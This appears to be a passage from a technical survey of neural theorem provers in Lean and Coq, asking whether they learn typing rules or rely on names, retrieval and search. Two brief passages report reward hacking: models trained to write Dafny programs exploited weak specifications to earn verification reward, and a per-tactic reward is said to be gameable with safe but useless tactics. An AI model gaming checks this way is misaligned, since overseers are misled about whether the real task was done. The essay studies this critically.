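The first tactic introduces four names, although the statement appears to contain only two integers and one assumption. The fourth comes from the definition of `≠`. In Lean, `a - b ≠ 0` means "`a - b = 0` implies `false`", so it is a function type, and `intros` can assume its input, `hab`. For the same reason, `h` is a function from proofs of `a = b` to proofs of `false`. By the rule for function calls, applying `h` to a proof of `a = b` would prove the current goal, `false`, so `apply h` makes `a = b` the new goal. The last tactic uses a lemma from Lean's library to derive `a = b` from `hab`.

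Behind the scenes, the tactics build a term. *LeanTree* (2025) describes how Lean starts with a hole of the theorem's type, called a metavariable. Each tactic fills one or more holes with terms that may contain new holes, and the proof is finished when none remain. Lean stores the result as a proof term:

```
λ (a b : ℤ) (h : a ≠ b),
  id (λ (hab : a - b = 0), h (int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero hab))
```

Here λ marks the inputs of a function, and `id` returns its argument unchanged. If someone replaces `int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero hab` with a hole, Lean reports the available variables and the type of the missing piece, `a = b`. Together, these are the proof state before the last tactic.

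The user can omit much of such a term, and Lean fills it in during elaboration. For instance, equality takes as an argument the type of the things it compares, and Lean infers that this type is ℤ. The lemma also takes `a` and `b` as arguments, which Lean infers from the type of `hab`. The kernel, a small program that users have to trust, then checks that the complete term has the type the theorem states.

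The kernel's guarantee is the same whether a model guessed the proof blindly or an expert wrote it, so a valid proof isn't evidence that the model followed the typing rules. The guarantee covers only the statement as written. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and raised the verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%. But the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs.

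### Which types the model receives

When a prover works one tactic at a time, its input is usually the proof state as Lean prints it. *Nazrin* (Aniva, Oikawa et al., 2026) calls this the presentation view, as opposed to the kernel view, in which Lean stores the terms themselves. The presentation view includes the type of every hypothesis and the goal, so the model doesn't have to infer that a hypothesis `hab` is a proof of `a - b = 0`.

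The printed proof state leaves out some of the types that the proof depends on. It doesn't show that `≠` stands for a function type, that `=` compares integers here, or that the library contains a lemma that proves `a = b` from `a - b = 0`. A model that writes `apply int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero hab` therefore has to get the lemma from somewhere else.

The model could have learned the type of `eq_of_sub_eq_zero`, but Lean's naming conventions make a shortcut possible. The name describes the lemma's type almost symbol by symbol: an equality ("eq") that follows from ("of") a difference being zero ("sub eq zero"). A model that has learned this convention could assemble the name from the goal and `hab` without having stored anything about the lemma. Many names in Lean's library describe types nearly this fully, whereas a Python name such as `width` only hints at a type.

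A prover can get the missing types by looking them up. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope et al., 2023) introduced ReProver, which retrieves a few lemmas and definitions from the library and adds them to the printed state before the model writes a tactic. ReProver proved 51.2% of the test theorems, against 47.6% for a version without retrieval. The modest difference suggests that the version without retrieval could often produce the right lemma names from memory or by following naming conventions.

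### Coq provers without identifiers

Two early provers for Coq went to the other extreme and removed nearly all names. ASTactic (2019) represents each part of a proof state as a syntax tree and encodes the tree with a neural network. TacTok (2020) adds the tactics used so far, in two models called Tac and Tok. According to Sanchez-Stern, First and colleagues (2022), in *Passport*, both systems erased the identifiers from the trees, including the names of variables, theorems, types and constructors. (A constructor builds values of a type. For natural numbers, Coq has `O` for zero and `S` for "one more than".)

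Two small goals show what this does to the input:

```
n, m : nat  ⊢  n <= n      true for every n
n, m : nat  ⊢  n <= m      false for some n and m
```

Without identifiers, both goals have the same tree, so the model can't tell which one is provable. Erasing identifiers also erases the type, because Coq has no built-in data types. Even `nat` is an identifier defined in a library, so without identifiers a number looks like a truth value. Designers who drop names to keep a model from relying on them can easily drop the types too.

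Sanchez-Stern and colleagues put the identifiers back. Their system, Passport, marks each identifier as a local variable, a constructor or a global definition, and gives the common ones a tag of their own. They tested it on CoqGym, a collection of 124 Coq projects, training on 97 of them and trying to prove 10,782 theorems from 26 others. These are the gains from the tags alone over a model similar to Tok:

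| Identifiers added | Names with their own tag | Increase in theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| Local variables | 135 | 0.5% |
| Constructors | 26 | 8% |
| Global definitions | 427 | 16% |
| All three | 588 | 33% |

The gain from local variables is about five theorems, which could easily be chance. When Sanchez-Stern and colleagues trained one of their models 20 times on the same data, the number of proved theorems varied between 1,256 and 1,294. The other gains are well outside this range.

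Each tag works like an arbitrary number, so the model had no information about how identifiers were spelled. The 33% gain must therefore come from information about which identifiers in the goal are the same as ones in the training proofs. This is largely information about the mathematics for global definitions and constructors, but for local variables it depends on naming habits, such as calling the first element of a list `hd`.

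The table doesn't show how much the types contributed. The 16% for global definitions covers the names of functions and theorems as well as types. Constructors also indicate types, since `S` can only build a natural number. Putting back only the names of types would have measured their contribution more directly.

Two further additions did use the wording of names. Splitting identifiers into parts, so that the model could connect `Rplus` (addition of real numbers) with `plus`, increased the number of proofs by 7% when all three categories were present. Adding the file and module where each identifier was defined increased the number by 12.6%. A model can use the module path in place of knowing what a symbol means. For example, the definitions of "and", "not" and "if and only if" all belong to the module `Coq.Init.Logic`, and a model can learn that a particular tactic often works on goals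 with many names from that module.

These results are dated, with the best single Passport model proving 12.7% of the theorems, but the weaker models still show why proof rates should be read with caution. Adding identifiers reportedly let an ASTactic-like model prove 304 more theorems, a 29% gain, which implies that it proved about 1,050 without them. A model that couldn't tell which types a goal mentioned could therefore prove nearly 10% of the test set, with Coq rejecting its mistakes and powerful tactics filling in details.

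### Training on the types inside proofs

Han and colleagues kept the names and gave the model much more practice with types. Human-written tactics provided only about 128,000 training examples, but every proof term contains many smaller terms, and Lean knows the type of each. PACT, short for proof artifact co-training, removes one such term at a time and turns the result into nine tasks. The answers below are for our theorem with `int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero hab` removed:

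| Task | The model receives | The model has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Next lemma | The proof state with goal `a = b` | `int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero` |
| Proof term | The same state | `int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero hab` |
| Skip-proof | The proof term with a gap | `int.eq_of_sub_eq_zero hab` |
| Type prediction | The proof term with a gap | `a = b` |
| State elaboration | The state as printed | The state with its implicit arguments |
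| Term elaboration | The proof term as printed | The term with its implicit arguments |
| Premise classification | The state and one lemma | Whether the missing term uses the lemma |
| Local context classification | The state | Which variables and hypotheses the missing term uses |
| Theorem naming | The theorem's statement | `int.sub_ne_zero_of_ne` |

Type prediction comes close to applying the typing rule for function calls. Because `h` takes a proof of `a = b`, the missing term after it must have type `a = b`. The prediction also requires the definition of `≠`, because the printed term gives the type of `h` as `a ≠ b`. The two elaboration tasks train the model to write out what Lean normally leaves implicit.

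Han and colleagues trained a transformer with 837 million parameters on different combinations of tasks and tested it on 3,071 theorems. In every case, a search program tried the model's suggested tactics in Lean:

| Training tasks | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Human-written tactics only | 32.2% |
| With next lemma and proof term | 40.0% |
| With the other seven tasks | 46.0% |
| With all nine | 48.4% |

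The seven tasks that include type prediction helped more than the two that most resemble proving, but this doesn't show that learning about types caused the gain. Han and colleagues didn't have the resources to test each task separately. Type prediction supplied about 1.7 million of the 16 million examples in its group, while premise classification supplied more than half. The seven tasks also allowed much longer training. The model trained on tactics alone did best after a billion tokens and then began to overfit, whereas the model that also trained on the seven tasks kept improving until 75 billion. Some of the benefit could come from more varied data. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, raised the result only to 33.6%, so ordinary protection against overfitting wasn't enough to produce the gain.

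The test results may also overstate the models' ability. Han and colleagues divided theorems between training and testing at random, which Yang and colleagues later showed is a problem because Lean's library often has groups of similar theorems. For example, two neighbouring theorems about quaternions (a kind of number with four components) have identical proofs, so a model trained on one could prove the other by copying.

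A second test set, made up of 2,807 theorems added to the library after Han and colleagues had collected their data, reduces this risk. The best model proved 37.1% of them, which is good evidence that it could do more than repeat proofs, although many of the new theorems were trivial. The single tactic `refl`, which checks whether two sides are equal by definition, proved 11.6% of them, compared with 1.1% of the original test set.

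PACT did not report accuracy on type prediction separately. That accuracy would be better evidence of what the model learned about types than the proof rate is, particularly if measured on lemmas and definitions new to the model.

### Graphs without variable names

A graph can leave out the irrelevant names that the printed text adds and keep the relevant types that the nameless tree loses. *Graph2Tac* (Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues, 2024) represents all of Coq's definitions and proof states as one large graph. A local variable has no name in the graph, only an edge to the place that introduces it. In the example above, both sides of `n <= n` would point to the same place, and the two sides of `n <= m` to different ones. The symbol `<=` and the type `nat` are edges to their definitions. The graph encodes Coq's internal terms, so it also contains arguments that the printed text would hide.

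The network, Graph2Tac, passes information along these edges for eight rounds, much as LambdaNet does for TypeScript. It learns a vector for each definition in the training data. For a new definition, it computes a vector from the definition's graph, starting with the vectors of everything the definition mentions. This raised the share of theorems proved from 17.4% to 26.1%.

For new theorems, the graph includes the statement but not the proof. The statement is the theorem's type, so Graph2Tac uses that type when it picks a recently added theorem as the argument of a tactic. One version of the model also receives the theorem's name. Using the type this way ties the model's choice more closely to types than anything in Passport or PACT, though the 8.7-point gain also includes the benefit from other new definitions, such as functions.

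A much simpler method did almost as well as Graph2Tac. It searches the 1,000 most recent proof steps for states that resemble the current one and suggests the tactics that people used there. It needs no training, and it proved 25.8% of the theorems. Each method proved many theorems that the other didn't, and together they proved 33.2%. Looking up similar proofs doesn't amount to learning typing rules, so Graph2Tac's proof rate of 26% doesn't show that it learned them.

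Aniva and colleagues applied the same idea to Lean 4 in February 2026. In their prover, Nazrin, two expressions that differ only in variable names, such as ∫f(x)dx and ∫f(y)dy, have the same graph. Constants, such as library functions, remain distinct. Nazrin also restricts the model to a small set of simple tactics, whose arguments come from a finite list. An algorithm produces training data by translating existing proofs into these tactics.

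After training on one part of Lean's standard library, Nazrin proved 57% of a sample from the next part. The corresponding figure for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, was 34%. Three conditions made both tests easier. The translation worked for only about 58% of theorems, and Aniva and colleagues drew the training and test sets from those. They also gave Nazrin perfect premise selection, so it did not have to find the relevant lemmas in the library. Finally, the program tries some tactics automatically before using the network.

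Local variable names cannot mislead Graph2Tac or Nazrin because of their input format, which rules out one of the shortcuts that affect code models. If their answers stay the same after the variables in a theorem are renamed, this is therefore not evidence of what they learned, whereas a model that reads text would have to learn that stability. The graph edges also give the network relations that a text model has to work out, such as which occurrences of `n` refer to the same variable.

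### Whole proofs without intermediate states

Despite these advantages, the field moved from graphs to language models that treat expressions as plain text, a shift Yang and colleagues were already describing in 2023. Many of these models no longer work tactic by tactic. *LeanDojo-v2* (Hsiang, George and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes step-by-step provers, which apply each tactic in Lean and read the new state before choosing the next, from whole-proof provers, which write the complete proof in one go.

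A whole-proof model for our theorem would receive only the statement. After writing `apply h`, it wouldn't get the new goal from Lean, because proof states don't appear in the source text of a proof. It would have to keep track of the goal itself or know from similar proofs what usually comes next. The designs therefore differ most in what they supply at this point, between the second tactic and the third (assuming a Coq version of the theorem where necessary):

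| Design | Input after `apply h` | What the right next tactic could mean |
|---|---|---|
| ASTactic | The shape of the state | The shape was enough, or the search got lucky |
| Passport | The shape, with tags for common identifiers | The model associates these identifiers with a tactic |
| PACT | The printed types, including the goal `a = b` | The model matched the goal to a lemma, by type or by name |
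| Graph2Tac and Nazrin | A graph of the state | The same, without help from variable names |
| Whole-proof model | The statement and the proof so far | The model kept track of the goal, or recalled a similar proof |

Whole-proof models are now very capable. Tan reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench, a set of competition and graduate-level problems. But such scores usually include a great deal of help from the checker. Goedel-Prover generated up to 25,600 candidate proofs for its hardest problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

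```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt has about a 92% chance of proving it at least once in 25,600 attempts, so it would solve most problems of that difficulty. The success rate of single attempts and the point at which a failed proof first goes wrong are more informative about the model than whether it eventually finds a proof.

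Lean can provide the second kind of information even for whole proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses it during training to score each tactic in a proof separately. A tactic that produces no error is a valid step under Lean's typing rules, even if the whole proof fails. This rewards the model for respecting types at every step. But as with code models trained on a type checker's output, the model could earn the reward by choosing safe tactics that achieve little.

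Whole-proof models are also better subjects for probing. In a step-by-step prover, the current goal is part of the prompt, so a probe could find it in the activations just because the model had copied the text, as probes on annotated Java could pick up the declared types. In a whole-proof model, the goal after `apply h` isn't written anywhere. If a probe could read it from the activations, even for new theorems, the model would have had to compute it.

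Even then, the experimenter would need to check whether the intermediate goals already appear in the model's context. Many systems reason in ordinary language before they answer, or read Lean's error messages and try again, and either text may contain those goals. A Lean proof can also state them. For example, a line that begins `have e : a = b` gives the type of `e`, so the model can later read that type from the proof instead of inferring it.

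## Testing whether provers respond to types or to names

Even a prover that writes a whole proof at once receives some types, because the theorem's statement declares them. To find out whether the model uses a declared type, an experimenter can change that type and leave everything else the same:

```lean
theorem t (a b : ℤ) : a - b + b = a
theorem t (a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a
```

The equation `a - b + b = a` is true for all integers (ℤ) but not for all natural numbers (ℕ), because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 where the usual answer would be negative. If `a` is 0 and `b` is 1, then `a - b` is 0, so `a - b + b` is 1, not 0.

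The natural-number version becomes true with an extra hypothesis, `b ≤ a`, but it then needs a different lemma from the integer version:

| Declared types and hypotheses | Is `a - b + b = a` true? | A short proof |
|---|---|---|
| `(a b : ℤ)` | Yes | `exact sub_add_cancel a b` |
| `(a b : ℕ)` | No | None |
| `(a b : ℕ) (h : b ≤ a)` | Yes | `exact Nat.sub_add_cancel h` |

A prover that uses the declared type should choose the right lemma for each true version. A successful proof isn't enough evidence that it does, because the tactic `omega` solves simple arithmetic problems for both types. A model that always writes `omega` would prove both true versions without using the type. An experimenter could instead compare the probabilities the model gives to the two lemmas, or offer the false statement and its negation and see which one the model tries to prove.

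The same test can check whether a prover relies on variable names or on types. Mathematicians usually write n and m for natural numbers, so a prover that relies on names would be more likely to choose `Nat.sub_add_cancel` for `(n m : ℤ)` than for `(a b : ℤ)`. A prover that relies on types would be equally likely to choose it in both cases.

### Renamed and rewritten statements

In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite kind of test. They changed the wording of theorems but kept the meaning, so a prover's success should ideally stay the same.

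They started with miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems, and had GPT-5.4 write 5 to 15 new versions of each Lean statement. Typical changes turn `a = b` into `b = a`, or `x ^ 2` into `x * x`. In one problem, the condition `x ^ 2 + 4 * x + 4 < 20` becomes `(x + 2) ^ 2 < 20`. GPT-5.4 then renamed the variables and hypotheses in a fifth of these versions.

Whether a rewrite keeps a statement's meaning can depend on types. For real numbers, `a / b = c` means the same as `a = c * b` as long as `b` isn't 0. But natural-number division rounds down in Lean, so `7 / 2 = 3` is true but `7 = 3 * 2` is false. Olejniczak and colleagues therefore checked the new versions by hand and required a Lean proof that each one is equivalent to the original. About 5,700 statements passed. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one of the provers in the test, helped write these proofs, so the collection may favour rewrites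 that are easy for this model.

Each prover then received either the original statement or a randomly chosen rewrite. These are the percentages of problems solved within eight attempts:

| Prover | Validation set, original | Validation set, rewritten | Test set, original | Test set, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.7 | 51.6 | 51.7 | 47.4 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 58.6 | 53.9 | 52.9 | 49.5 |
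| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 78.4 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 59.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, with written reasoning | 78.1 | 75.9 | 71.0 | 68.5 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, with written reasoning | 81.1 | 79.5 | 74.6 | 72.9 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B, with written reasoning | 73.4 | 70.9 | 68.2 | 66.5 |

Every prover scored between 1.6 and 7.3 percentage points lower on the rewrites. Allowing repeated attempts hides part of the effect. With a single attempt, the three provers that write out their reasoning lost between 2.8 and 4.7 points. Some rewrites help, so the averages also hide large changes on individual problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts at some original statements but succeeded in all 16 attempts at a reworded version.

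These losses are much smaller than those on TF-Bench, where renaming reduced the models' accuracy by more than a third. But TF-Bench also renamed types and library functions, which the Lean rewrites did not change.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 without written reasoning lost 7.3 points on the validation set but only 2.0 on the test set. Olejniczak and colleagues think this is because the model depends on the wording of the problems its developers used to select it. If so, the loss reflects familiarity with those problems more than names or types. The rewritten theorems also keep most of the original theorem's name, such as `mathd_algebra_405`, which could help a model recall a problem from its training data.

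### The missing figure for renaming

A renamed theorem has the same proof apart from the names, so any consistent change in success is due to the text. Part of the loss on rewritten theorems, however, could come from slightly longer proofs, because rewriting can add a step. Suppose that `h` states `5 = n + 1`. Then `h.symm`, the same equation reversed, proves `n + 1 = 5`, but Lean rejects it as a proof of `1 + n = 5`. The two statements mean the same thing but are different types, so the prover also has to show that `n + 1` equals `1 + n`.

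Olejniczak and colleagues report only the combined effect. They renamed about a fifth of the versions, always in addition to another rewrite, so even a large effect of renaming would hardly show in their averages. If renaming alone lowered success by 10 points, it would account for about 2 points of the average loss, and the results could look the same if it had no effect. Measuring the effect of renaming would require comparing each renamed version with the same rewrite under its original names.

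Olejniczak and colleagues point out that when two statements lead to the same proof state, a step-by-step prover starts from the same input and has the same chance of success on both. Renaming variables can still affect the prover, because the printed proof state contains their names.

### Dividing the attempts among several versions

The proposed remedy uses the prover's inconsistency instead of removing it. The program generates several equivalent versions of a theorem, divides the attempts equally among them, and converts any proof it finds into a proof of the original. If s₁ to s_K are the chances of success on K versions and the program makes N independent attempts in all, the chance of finding a proof is:

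```
1 − (1 − s₁)^(N/K) · (1 − s₂)^(N/K) · … · (1 − s_K)^(N/K)
```

Suppose a prover never solves one version of a theorem but solves a second version in half of its attempts. If it makes all eight attempts at one version chosen at random, it has about a 50% chance of finding a proof. If it makes four attempts at each version, the chance is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

To produce the versions, the program applies lemmas from Lean's library that state an equality or an equivalence. It then ranks the results by the probability the prover assigns to their text, and keeps the top seven along with the original. With 64 attempts, this raised the score of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, run without written reasoning, from 79.5% to 81.5% on the validation problems and from 66.8% to 67.6% on the test problems. Goedel-Prover-SFT always did better when it used all its attempts on the original.

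The method helped more on Ineq-Comp, a benchmark that alters inequality problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 66.7% of the original inequalities within 64 attempts but only 37.3% of the altered ones. Dividing the attempts raised its success rate on the altered problems to 45.5%. The altered problems aren't strictly equivalent to the originals, so they may also be harder.

The remedy doesn't change the model, so a higher score with it is no evidence that the prover has learned more about types. Ranking versions by their probability works only because the prover does better on some wordings than on others.

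A different remedy is to train on altered statements, as EvolProver does. It solved 34.0% of the altered inequalities within 32 attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 34.8% without the rewriting method and 40.8% with it. EvolProver's success rate fell less from the original to the altered problems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2's did without rewriting, but EvolProver also solved fewer of the originals.

### Unfamiliar definitions

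In *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026), experts made larger changes by hand. The benchmark has 321 university-level problems, 298 of them with Lean statements. Thirty of the problems have a version that looks substantially different but relies on the same mathematics. For example, one problem is to prove that the set of all weighted averages of three points is a certain triangle. Its counterpart is to prove that this triangle is the smallest convex set containing the three points.

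Yuan and colleagues found that most models solved the originals substantially more often than the reworked versions. This is weak evidence about types, because the new version introduces a concept that the original spelled out. A model could apply Lean's typing rules correctly and still fail because it hasn't learned how the library defines the smallest convex set. The sample is also small. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved about 22% of the whole benchmark, and at that rate it would solve only six or seven of the 30 originals.

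In another test that bears more directly on types, Yuan and colleagues gave general-purpose language models Lean code that looks wrong but compiles, and asked the models to explain the code and predict whether it would compile. The models could often explain what the code meant but wrongly predicted that it wouldn't compile. Understanding a statement and knowing whether it is well typed are evidently separate abilities. The test used deliberately misleading code, so the models may do much better on ordinary code.

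Program verification provides less familiar types. To verify a program, a tool generates logical statements that must be true if the program is correct, and someone has to prove them. In *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions*, Xu, Luan and colleagues (2026) collected 600 such statements, half of them from real C code, including parts of the Linux kernel. They used expert-written rules to translate all 600 into Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). Of these, 247 involve data types missing from the standard libraries.

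The best specialised prover solved 2.08% of the statements on its first attempt, or about 12 of 600. Unfamiliar types can't fully explain this low rate, because even if all the successes had been among the 353 statements without custom types, the rate there would have been only 3.5%. The statements are also long, and Xu and colleagues deliberately removed hints that the original programmers had added to make the proofs easier.

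A Lean counterpart to TF-Bench would separate these causes better. It would define a new type with invented names for its operations, supply every lemma the proof requires, and keep the theorem as short as the familiar one it is based on. A prover that could apply the typing rules to the supplied lemmas should do almost as well on the new theorem as on the original.

### What Lean's error messages reveal

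When a proof fails, Lean says where and why. These messages can show whether a prover made a type error or got stuck for another reason, but a message doesn't always match its cause. In the table, the first example comes from the proof that two different integers have a nonzero difference, and the others, apart from the row for unsolved goals, come from the statement `a - b + b = a`:

| Lean's message | Example | Does it indicate a lack of type knowledge? |
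|---|---|---|
| Type mismatch | `exact hab` where the goal is `a = b` and `hab : a - b = 0` | Usually, because the term doesn't have the type the goal requires |
| Failed instance search | `exact sub_add_cancel a b` for natural numbers | Yes, because the lemma doesn't apply to this type |
| Unknown identifier | `exact int_sub_add_back a b`, a name that doesn't exist | Not of the rules, but the model may not know what the library contains |
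| Unsolved goals | The proof ends with one goal still open | Not by itself, since every step may be well typed |
| Failed tactic | `omega` on the false natural-number statement | The message alone doesn't settle it |

In instance search, Lean checks that a type has the operations and laws a general lemma needs. `sub_add_cancel` needs every element of the type to have a negative, which is true of the integers but not the natural numbers. If a model applies the lemma to natural numbers, instance search fails, and this error is the clearest sign that the model ignored the declared type.

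A type mismatch is slightly less clear because, in the example, a model may correctly treat `a - b = 0` and `a = b` as mathematically equivalent without registering that they are different types in Lean. This would fit what Yuan and colleagues found about explaining code and predicting what compiles.

The failed `omega` is the most misleading case. A prover that confuses natural numbers with integers may try to prove the false statement, and Lean would report only that the tactic failed. The same message appears when a true statement is too hard for the tactic, so counting error messages would not reveal this type confusion.

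Unknown-identifier errors can also result from recall. If an experimenter renames the hypothesis `h` to `h1` and the model still writes `apply h`, it has probably reproduced a familiar proof without adapting it to the new statement. Lean would report an unknown identifier, although every type in the proof may be right if `h` is read as `h1`.

If provers often failed because they didn't know which lemmas exist or what types they have, it should help to supply that information. Nabi, Vogl and Nabi (2026), in *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?*, tested this on miniF2F's 488 problems. Before the first attempt, their program searched Lean's library for names related to the problem and gave the model the exact names and types it found. The model then had up to 32 attempts and saw Lean's error messages after each failure:

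| Model | Solved without library entries | Solved with library entries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 | 62 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 205 | 204 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 237 | 235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 365 | 359 |

The library entries didn't raise any model's total. Each Goedel model is a Qwen3 model of the same size with further training on Lean proofs, and that training made a far larger difference. It could have taught the models the typing rules, the contents of the library or common patterns of proof, but the totals don't show which of these it did.

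The result also doesn't prove that missing types are harmless. The program matched entries by the beginnings of their names, so it may often have supplied the wrong ones. The models could also use the error messages to correct mistakes. By contrast, ReProver, which uses a trained retrieval system, did gain from extra lemmas.

### Rewarding each tactic that Lean accepts

Lean's messages can also serve as a training signal. Earlier systems usually rewarded a model only when its whole proof passed. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* adds a score for every tactic:

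```
whole proof passes                                  →   1 for every tactic
proof fails, tactic comes before the first error    →  −0.05
proof fails, tactic has the first error or is later →  −0.10
```

Tactics after the first error receive the lower score even if Lean finds nothing wrong with them, because they build on an invalid step. A failed attempt at the theorem about the difference of two integers might look like this:

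| Tactic | Lean's response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `intro a b h hab` | No error | −0.05 |
| `apply h` | No error | −0.05 |
| `exact hab` | Type mismatch | −0.10 |

The training method is a version of GRPO, which Biagiola and colleagues also used. Suppose the model attempts a theorem eight times and succeeds twice. Every token in a failed proof then gets a value of about −0.58, which makes the model less likely to write it again. The first token of each tactic gets an additional value, the tactic's score minus the success rate of 0.25. This is −0.30 for the two valid tactics, `intro` and `apply`, and −0.35 for the invalid one, `exact`, which brings their totals to −0.88 and −0.93.

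The model therefore learns to avoid all three, and the type error only slightly more than the others. The extra penalty also falls on `exact`, although the mistake was choosing `hab` as its argument. The method puts the score on the first token because that token determines the kind of step, and this worked better on miniF2F than spreading the score over the whole tactic. It teaches types only indirectly, since an ill-typed step often has the right tactic and the wrong argument. The score also does not depend on which error Lean reported.

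The researchers trained the prover STP-Lean on 10,000 theorems and tested it on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. These are the percentages solved within 32 and 64 attempts:

| Further training | miniF2F, 32 | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| Reward for whole proofs only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
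| Tactic scores, but with the same penalty for every tactic in a failed proof | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| Tactic scores as above | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |

The full method did better than rewarding whole proofs alone in three of the four comparisons and equalled it in the other. But the third row makes it doubtful that Lean's verdicts on individual tactics caused the gain. There, every tactic in a failed proof gets the same penalty, so the tactic scores depend only on whether the whole proof passed, not on which steps were well typed. The model still did about as well as the full method on miniF2F. It did about one point worse on ProofNet, and repeated measurements of these benchmark results varied by up to 0.8 points. Much of the gain on miniF2F may therefore come from putting extra weight on the choice of tactic.

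Researchers could check whether such training improves a model's use of types by testing the model before and after on pairs such as the integer and natural-number statements. A model that had only learned to choose safer tactics would prove more theorems overall but still confuse the two types.

### Steering provers towards written reasoning

Kirtania and Iyer (2025), in *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, changed provers' activations directly. They used the method of average differences that Lucchetti and Guha applied to type prediction, but their pairs contrasted a prompt for a proof step with the same prompt plus reasoning in ordinary language. They began with 10,000 pairs and kept about 7,400 for which the model gave two different valid steps.

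Kirtania and Iyer looked for layers where the two kinds of prompt produced especially dissimilar activations, such as layers 24 and 25 in one model. While the model wrote a proof, they added 0.8 times the steering vector at those layers. They tested three models with 7 billion parameters on the 244 problems in miniF2F's test set:

| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B | 26.6% | 28.1% |
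| InternLM2-7B | 28.7% | 32.4% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 48.2% | 66.4% |

The size of the largest gain is uncertain. One comparison lists 117 proofs for the unsteered InternLM2.5-StepProver, but a breakdown by length lists 128. In a test of different groups of layers with another search setting, the steered model reached only 50% to 52%. On PutnamBench's 657 Lean problems, this model solved six without steering and seven with it, while InternLM2-7B solved four either way.

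Kirtania and Iyer also used random vectors as a control and concluded that the gains depend on the vector's direction. For comparison, they fine-tuned InternLM2 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Steering did better than the smaller version of LoRA and worse than the larger one.

These results provide little evidence about types. Both prompts in a pair concern the same proof step, so any representation of that step's types should largely cancel out, leaving the effect of ordinary language. Consistent with this, the steered models wrote structured comments along with their proofs. The comments could help a model keep track of its goals, but Kirtania and Iyer found that it sometimes succeeded even when its informal reasoning was wrong. Steering with a vector built from Lean examples also led a model to prove one Rocq problem that it had failed to solve without steering. A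 single problem is too little evidence that the two languages share a mechanism, and a general push towards written reasoning could have had the same effect.

### A test that combines steering with a probe

To study types, the two prompts in each pair should differ only in a type. The statement `a - b + b = a` would be a poor choice for a probe, because the type of `a` is written in the prompt and the model could simply copy it. A function makes the test harder:

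```lean
theorem t (f : ℕ → ℤ) (m n : ℕ) : f n - f m + f m = f n
theorem t (f : ℕ → ℕ) (m n : ℕ) : f n - f m + f m = f n
```

The variables `m` and `n` are natural numbers in both versions. The subtraction is on integers only if `f` returns an integer, so the model has to combine the declaration of `f` with the rule for function calls. The version in which `f` returns integers is true, and the other is false because `f n` could be 0 and `f m` could be 1.

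A probe would predict the type of `f n - f m` from the model's activations after it has processed that expression. It would need the same controls as a probe for Python types, especially a simple classifier that uses only the surrounding text, because the last type in the declaration of `f` gives the answer here. That shortcut would fail on statements with several functions, or with one function applied to the result of another.

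The experimenter could then replace the pattern for an integer result with the pattern for a natural-number result and let the model continue. If the model uses the pattern, it should become less likely to write `sub_add_cancel` and more likely to try to prove `f m ≤ f n`. The replacement could produce part of this effect just by making names that begin with `Nat.` more probable, so the test should also include theorems whose correct next step has no type in its name.
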